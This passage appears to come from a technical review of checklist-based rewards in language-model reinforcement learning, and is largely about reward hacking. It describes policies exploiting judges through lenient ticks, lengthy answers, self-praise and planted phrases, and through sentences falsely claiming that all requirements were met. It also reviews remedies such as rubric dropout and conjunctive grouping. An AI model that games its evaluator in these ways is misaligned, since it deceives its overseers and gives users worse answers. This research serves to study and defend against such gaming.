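| Correlation between items | 1 item | 4 items | 16 items | 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
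| 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

With a correlation of 0.25, the advantage is at most twice that of a single item, however long the checklist. Most of the improvement comes from the first few items.

The correlation is affected by whether the judge gives all its verdicts in one reading or considers each item in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls as its main method, to avoid halo effects. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that separate calls halved the halo effect when language models graded several aspects of student essays. In the table, halving the correlation from 0.25 to 0.125 raises the trick's advantage with sixteen items from 0.29 to 0.37. This assumes that the trick still affects each item as strongly. If the trick works mainly by improving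 the judge's overall impression, separate calls would weaken it, and the advantage might fall instead.

Repeated judging doesn't remove a shared bias either. As Sunkavalli puts it, repetition "sharpens a biased number".

Summing sixteen independent items also amplifies real improvements. One that raises every item's pass rate from 50% to 57.9% gets a normalised advantage of 0.63, instead of 0.16 with a single item, so the policy can learn it from fewer responses. Errors that affect only one item matter less. If a phrase raises the pass rate of just one of the sixteen items by the same amount, its advantage is 0.04, a quarter of what it would be if that item were the whole reward. A checklist therefore reduces the effect of quirks in how the judge reads particular items, but not the effect of a bias toward length or confidence that runs through all its verdicts.

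Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, express the benefit as a limit on how often a checklist prefers the worse of two responses:

P(error) ≤ exp( −(w·μ)² / (2·wᵀΣw) ),

where w contains the weights, μ measures how strongly each item favors the better response, and Σ contains the variances and correlations of the items' errors. Adding informative items increases the numerator, while overlapping items also increase the denominator. If two items ask nearly the same thing, their subject counts twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how much such overlap can matter when training adds up separate rewards. The correlations between them accounted for 34% of the variance of a sum of two rewards and 57% for a sum of four.

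The proof assumes that every item favors the better response on average. That assumption fails when the worse response has a style that all the items reward, and adding items then makes the wrong choice more likely.

Shen and colleagues found that item quality matters too. On JudgeBench, a test made of difficult response pairs, GPT-4o chose the better response 55.6% of the time without a checklist. Accuracy fell to 42.9% with items a model had written from the prompt alone, but rose to 66.8% with items written after seeing sample responses. The team then split broad items into narrower ones, which raised the average number from 7.4 to about 20, and removed overlapping or misleading items. Accuracy reached 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with weights that allow for correlations. Because the team made both changes together, the separate effect of adding items is unknown. The test also used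 fixed responses, so no policy could exploit the items.

### From rule-based rewards to checklists

OpenAI used a reward of this kind for safety training, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted a model to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They broke the desired behavior into short statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language", because language models classify specific statements more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. Their largest grader classified 93.6% of the statements correctly, and their smallest 43.8%.

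This reward was already fine-grained, because the grader supplied its probability that each statement was true. Mu and colleagues also multiplied these probabilities to estimate how well a response fitted broader classes such as "ideal". This gave 18 to 23 numbers per response, depending on the type of request. They added a weighted sum of these numbers to an ordinary reward model's score. They learned the weights from artificial examples, so that the total ranked ideal responses above flawed ones and flawed ones above those with forbidden content. Fitting the total to whole rankings gives some protection against compensation, at least for the kinds of response in the examples.

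Human evaluators found that 97.3% of the trained model's responses were free of unsafe content and that it answered 97.0% of harmless requests. For a model trained on human safety labels, the figures were 100% and 84.7%. The combined F1 scores were 97.1 for the first model and 91.7 for the second. The evaluators were on the research team but didn't know which model had written each response. The experiment compared sources of feedback, and no run used a coarser version of the same reward.

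Gunjal and colleagues extended the idea to medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each prompt had its own checklist instead of sharing one set of rules with all the others. A language model wrote the checklists, usually with the help of a reference answer, and they averaged about 7.5 items. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested two ways of scoring. In *itemised* scoring, the judge gives a verdict on each item and the formula adds them up. In *whole-checklist* scoring, the judge reads all the items and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

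Whole-checklist scoring did best overall. It beat 1–10 ratings without a checklist by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on the multiple-choice test GPQA, in relative terms. Another experiment used some HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What the judge saw when giving a 1–10 rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
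| Also a checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Also a checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Also a checklist written by people | 34.8% |

All five policies trained on ratings with the same scale, so the gains came from the information given to the judge, not from a coarser or finer reward. Giving the judge a reference answer without any checklist also produced much of the improvement. HealthBench scores responses with checklists, which may favor policies trained on them, but this can't explain the gain on GPQA.

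*KMed-31B Technical Report* (NAVER, 2026) compares the two methods by training a medical model with each for 200 steps. With itemised scoring, responses met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9% for whole-checklist scoring, but grew to about twice the length. On the difficult part of HealthBench, itemised scoring led 56.2 to 50.5, but after an adjustment for length it trailed 3.8 to 31.9. The report suggests that extra items eventually stop changing the judge's overall rating, while itemised scoring keeps rewarding each one. If so, the coarser 1–10 rating works a little like a cap on the reward, although the cap's position depends on the judge's impression rather than a fixed rule.

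*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a method from NVIDIA, has the judge score each response on just one yes/no principle, such as clarity or accuracy, so there is nothing to sum. The team extracted about 33,000 principles, 1,414 of them distinct, from people's written comments on responses. They chose yes/no answers because people often disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 on a rating scale, and they left out the 13.8% of principles that a response met only partly.

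When each prompt is judged on only one principle, a response can't make up for failing a hard item by passing easy ones. But if that principle is clarity, responses can become less accurate without losing reward, unless the judge lets accuracy affect its verdict. The policy has to learn accuracy and other qualities from prompts judged on those principles.

Although the labels are yes or no, the training reward in RLBFF is continuous:

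reward = log P(yes) − log P(no).

Raising the judge's probability of "yes" from 55% to 97% adds 3.3 to this reward. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% still adds 2.3, even though the verdict was already hardly in doubt. With 0/1 verdicts sampled from the same probabilities, that second change would add only 0.009 on average. Because this reward has no ceiling, the policy can keep gaining by making the judge more certain.

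Training Qwen3-32B this way raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of general helpfulness, from 44.0 to 55.6. This result supports training on explicit principles, but it doesn't show whether the yes/no form helped, because Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy on the plain yes/no verdicts or on a sum of several principles.

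## Reward hacking under checklist rewards and other ways to combine the items

A policy can raise its checklist reward in two ways without writing better answers. The judge may tick an item that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet more items and still be a worse answer. Suppose a checklist for a question about a child's fever includes "explains when to see a doctor". If a response says only "watch for changes" and gets the tick, the judge has made a mistake. A response that explains the point correctly, but only after three pages on rare diseases, deserves the tick but may be little use to a worried parent. A more accurate judge would correct the first response's score but not the second's.

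### Measuring wrong ticks

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far a training judge's ticks drift from those of a better judge. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical and scientific prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Each prompt had just under 30 checklist items on average. Every 20 steps, the policy answered questions from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, and both the training judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The gold judge costs about 20 times as much, so grading every training response with it would be too expensive.

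The *score gap* is the training judge's score minus the gold judge's. *Overclaim* is the share of items that the training judge ticks and the gold judge rejects. If all items have equal weight, the score gap equals overclaim minus the share of items that only the gold judge ticks. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel in the score gap but not in overclaim. Here almost all the errors were items that only the training judge ticked, since the gold judge alone ticked at most 3.1% of items.

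On the medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. A judge that is too lenient by a constant amount could produce a large gap, but it couldn't make the gold score fall while its own score rises. On the science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak, but every late response ran to the length limit, so some of the drop may come from answers that were cut off.

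In both measures, the two judges use the same checklist. This can detect wrong ticks, but not whether an answer has become worse in a way the checklist doesn't cover. Detecting that requires judging the answers without the checklist or with criteria that weren't used in training.

### What a stronger judge prevents

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did both kinds of test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

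They measured wrong ticks only among the items that the training judge had newly ticked since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The measure is the weighted share of these items that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Items wrongly ticked before training, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Items wrongly ticked before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
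| New ticks that were wrong, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New ticks that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern with the weaker judge in medicine.

The share of new ticks that are wrong can rise even if their number doesn't, because real improvements may become rarer. If the policy first gains 39 wrong ticks and 61 correct ones, and later gains 39 wrong and only 21 correct, the share rises from 39% to 65%. HealthBench scores give separate evidence of harm. With the weaker judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

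The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of errors, the judge passed an item with several requirements when the response met only some of them, such as giving a dose but not how often to take it. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response left unsaid. In the other 29%, it accepted a related but different point.

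Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without a panel. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt with the checklist in view, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to those responses with and without the checklist. The smaller the difference, the more the policy writes by default as if it could see the checklist. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weaker judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

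### More items met, worse answers

Training with the more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still made the answers worse. On medical questions, the panel of three models compared the trained policy with the starting model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the checklists, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The same models made both comparisons, so the training judge's errors in marking checklist items can't explain the reversal.

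On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 points, while those for factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. In a comparison of all four runs, using the stronger training judge instead of the weaker one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the mix of items in the checklists. Items that require a response to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that require it to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. It's easy to list facts that a good answer should include but hard to list every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of "contain" items that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other items they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The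 responses also grew longer and made more false claims. This evidence is only correlational, because no run changed the balance of the items.

No humans compared the answers, so the panel's verdict without checklists may have its own biases. Language-model judges usually prefer longer answers, but that can't explain this verdict because the panel preferred the shorter ones.

### Which planted biases spread, and how fast

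In the planted-bias experiments introduced in the first section, Wang and colleagues gave a bonus for one of four features: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed output format. Because they knew the bias, they could identify when hacking began. They looked for the first step at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among top-scoring responses passed set thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

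The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses.

| Training data | Planted bias | Early odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
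| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | – | not seen |
| VerInstruct (instruction following) | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | – | not seen |

On both datasets, the features associated with failure took longest to spread. A likely reason is that ordinary training at first made them rarer, or at least didn't make them more common. These results come from six runs, but changing the size of the bonus didn't change the order.

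Once hacking had begun, most features spread quickly, but the fixed format did not. Its frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Even when asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Hacking that began late could still do the most damage. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training on VerInstruct and 33.3 after training without a planted bias. It scored 27.3 with the bias for words or format and 23.7 with the bias for self-praise. On HealthBench, the model scored 44.4 with the bias for words and 43.2 with the bias for blessing phrases, slightly above the starting 42.8 but below the 47.4 it reached without a bias. A developer who compares only the start and end of such a run could miss the hacking because the score improved.

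### Scoring a random subset of items

Rubric Dropout, the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, leaves the checklist unchanged but counts only a random subset of its items at each training step. It usually drops 30% or 50% of the items and always keeps at least three. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same items so that they stay comparable. The judge already checks every item in a single call, so the method needs no extra judging.

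Item dropout could help under GRPO. Suppose seven of eight responses tie and the eighth does better. Without dropout, the eighth response's advantage is 2.65 whether it leads by one item or by five. If each item has a 50% chance of being dropped, a one-item lead disappears half the time, and the average advantage falls to 1.32. A five-item lead survives 97% of the time, and the average advantage is 2.56. Dropout therefore favors responses that do better on several items over those that exploit a single item. It does not protect against a confident tone that makes the judge more lenient on every item, because the tone then raises the score on any subset.

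The table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, after the peak.

| Model | Medicine: no dropout / 30% / 50% | Science: no dropout / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

On Qwen3-8B, 50% dropout also reduced overclaim from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Peak gold scores were about the same with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. Even with 50% dropout, the science score fell from a peak of 69.8 to an average of 57.4 late in training.

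Almost every number comes from a single run. Only Qwen3-4B in medicine had a second run with 50% dropout. The first run scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout, so the medical gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The science gains are more convincing because they appear in all six comparisons and reach 7 points.

Dropout removes little signal when checklists are long, since 15 of 30 items still allow many different scores. During training, rewards on the full checklist stayed within about a point of those without dropout. With 60% dropout, however, the medical gold score fell to 27.7, below the 28.2 without dropout. Yang and colleagues think the remaining items no longer covered everything that matters.

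The opposite approach gave more weight to the items on which a group's responses differ most. These items provide the most signal, but the gold score fell to 27.0 and overclaim rose to 42.2%. They may often be the items the policy is learning to exploit.

Near-duplicate items weaken dropout. If two items have the same requirement, dropping each with a 50% chance removes the requirement only 25% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups items with similar wording and drops them together. It had a higher gold score than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model and subject, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But in an earlier pair of runs with Qwen3-4B in medicine, Block Dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout, 25.1 to 26.2.

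### Groups of items that must all hold

*Conjunctive grouping* changes how items add up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts a medical checklist of 20 to 30 items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what to do next. A group earns its items' combined weight only if all of them hold:

reward = Σₖ Wₖ · (1 if every item in group k holds, otherwise 0) / Σₖ Wₖ,

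where Wₖ is the combined weight of group k.

In the chest-pain example from the previous section, response A told the family to call an ambulance, B didn't, and both scored 0.6. Suppose one group contains calling an ambulance and resting (combined weight 4), another contains the two questions to the patient (2), and a third contains the causes, diet, diary and sympathy items (4). A still scores 0.6, but B drops to 0.2, because resting earns nothing without calling an ambulance and the third group is incomplete without sympathy. If B adds a sympathetic sentence, it completes the third group and ties with A at 0.6. Grouping therefore stops easy items from making up for a missed critical item in the same group, but a separate group of easy items can still make up for it.

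The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, which names a fault such as delaying urgent care. A response with that fault gets no credit for the group.

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B with three random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which didn't supply the training rewards, graded the responses on *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own items for each question. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

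| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same items, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one 1–10 rating for the whole response | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with four levels of credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
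| Weighted sum, maximum response length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical items count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL coefficient of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the same items, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of that drop. Shorter responses and different weights hardly helped. The KL penalty restored appropriateness, mainly by keeping the policy close to where it started.

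Groups with four levels of credit did as well as groups with two, and so did a single 1–10 rating of the whole checklist, a method Gunjal and colleagues had tested earlier. The improvement therefore didn't come from making the reward coarser. In all these versions, no item earns points by itself. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring arithmetic, because the judge's task changed too. The judge was told that everything in a group must hold, and it gave one verdict for each group. Multiplying separate verdicts on the same items would have been a cleaner test.

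Wrongly ticked checklist items and worse answers both contributed to the result. The weighted sum raised coverage by 17.7 points when scored by a judge from the training judge's family, but by only 5.5 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so much of the apparent gain depended on a lenient judge. Even the smaller gain came with a 28-point fall in appropriateness.

No version trained on checklist rewards both learned much and returned appropriateness to its starting level. The group scores are still added together, so extra material raises the reward. ProRubric's responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 with the weighted sum.

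The content of the checklist mattered about as much as how its items were combined. The researchers added one item to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, nearly as much as word-for-word grouping did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. Some gain is unsurprising, since the new item covers almost the same things as the physicians' criteria, but the result still supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that missing items are part of the problem.

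The effect of the weighted sum also depends on the subject. In a test on four subjects with more general criteria, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, word-for-word grouping recovered about 3 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

In medicine, ordinary training on example answers did better than training with any of these rewards. Each example was the attempt with the highest checklist score out of six. Training on them raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric on HealthBench, though the model lost about 5 points on each of two multiple-choice tests. The checklists were evidently good enough to choose among six answers, which applies much weaker selection than hundreds of training steps.

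The policy gets less training signal as the groups of items get larger. With all items in a single group, rewards were identical within 63% to 66% of the groups of sampled responses, so the policy learned nothing from them. Appropriateness stayed the same, but coverage was 1.5 points lower than with two to five item groups.

### Strict verdicts on partly met items

Another remedy keeps the weighted sum but changes how each item is judged. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. The judge could mark each item as fully, partly or not satisfied, which was at first scored as 1, 0.5 or 0. But strong judges disagreed most about "partly", both with each other and with human experts.

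StepFun therefore reduced the three grades to two, always choosing the stricter option. "Partly satisfied" counts as a fail for an item that describes something good and as a full violation for an item that describes a fault.

This rule addresses the most common error that Mahmoud and colleagues found, in which a judge passes an item that the response only partly meets. Their judges already had instructions to tick an item only if the response met all of it. An explicit middle grade may work better than that instruction, because the judge can record partial success without giving a pass. The rule also turns doubtful cases into false fails, which usually do less harm in training than false passes.

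The rule doesn't remove all the noise from the middle grade. If two readings of the same response give "partly" and "not satisfied" on a desirable item, the difference in reward falls from 0.5 to 0. If they give "partly" and "fully", it rises from 0.5 to 1. The rule therefore reduces noise only if judges confuse "partly" with "not satisfied" often enough relative to how often they confuse it with "fully". It also removes the reward for partial progress, so a report that supports four of five required claims earns no more on that item than one that supports none.

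StepFun's training reward rose steadily under PPO, but the report doesn't compare the strict rule with the original three grades in training. The model's good results are therefore weak evidence of whether the strict rule helped.

### All or nothing

The strictest way to combine the items is an all-or-nothing reward, which a response earns only by meeting every item. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using a checklist for each prompt and a judge they had trained on human verdicts. They compared three rewards: the share of items met, all-or-nothing, and the average of the two. The table shows the percentage of test responses that met every item.

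| Reward | Complex single requests | Instructions from earlier in the conversation | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Share of items met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Average of the two rewards | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the highest average, but the test favors it because both count only responses that meet every item. He et al. acknowledge this match. A policy trained on partial credit might have met more items in total, but the comparison doesn't include that figure.

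Some of the numbers also look wrong. The three results for the mixed reward average 52.8, not the reported 55.7. If the separate results are right, the mixed reward did worst of the three rewards. Partial credit apparently made the model much worse at single requests and much better at longer conversations, a pattern that neither of the other rewards shows. The comparison includes no measure of variation between runs.

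Early policies also hacked the reward in a familiar way, by adding sentences claiming that the response met all the requirements. The judge sometimes scored responses as if these claims were true. The team added two items to every checklist, one against artifacts such as long self-evaluations and one against responses that break off before the end. They report that the hacking stopped, and that it returned when they removed the items. Such items are especially powerful under an all-or-nothing reward, because a response that fails one loses the whole reward. On a ten-item checklist with equal weights and partial credit, it would lose only a tenth.

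All-or-nothing rewards suit short checklists and policies that already meet most items. AdvancedIF's test prompts have about six to ten items each, and the model met all of them about half the time before training. Suppose a policy meets each item 92% of the time, independently of the others. With 8 items, 51% of responses pass, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses have identical rewards, which provide no training signal. With 30 items, as in the medical checklists, only 8% of responses pass, and about half the groups have identical rewards.

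Judge errors add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of the items that a response meets, a perfect response passes 78% of the time with 8 items but only 40% of the time with 30.
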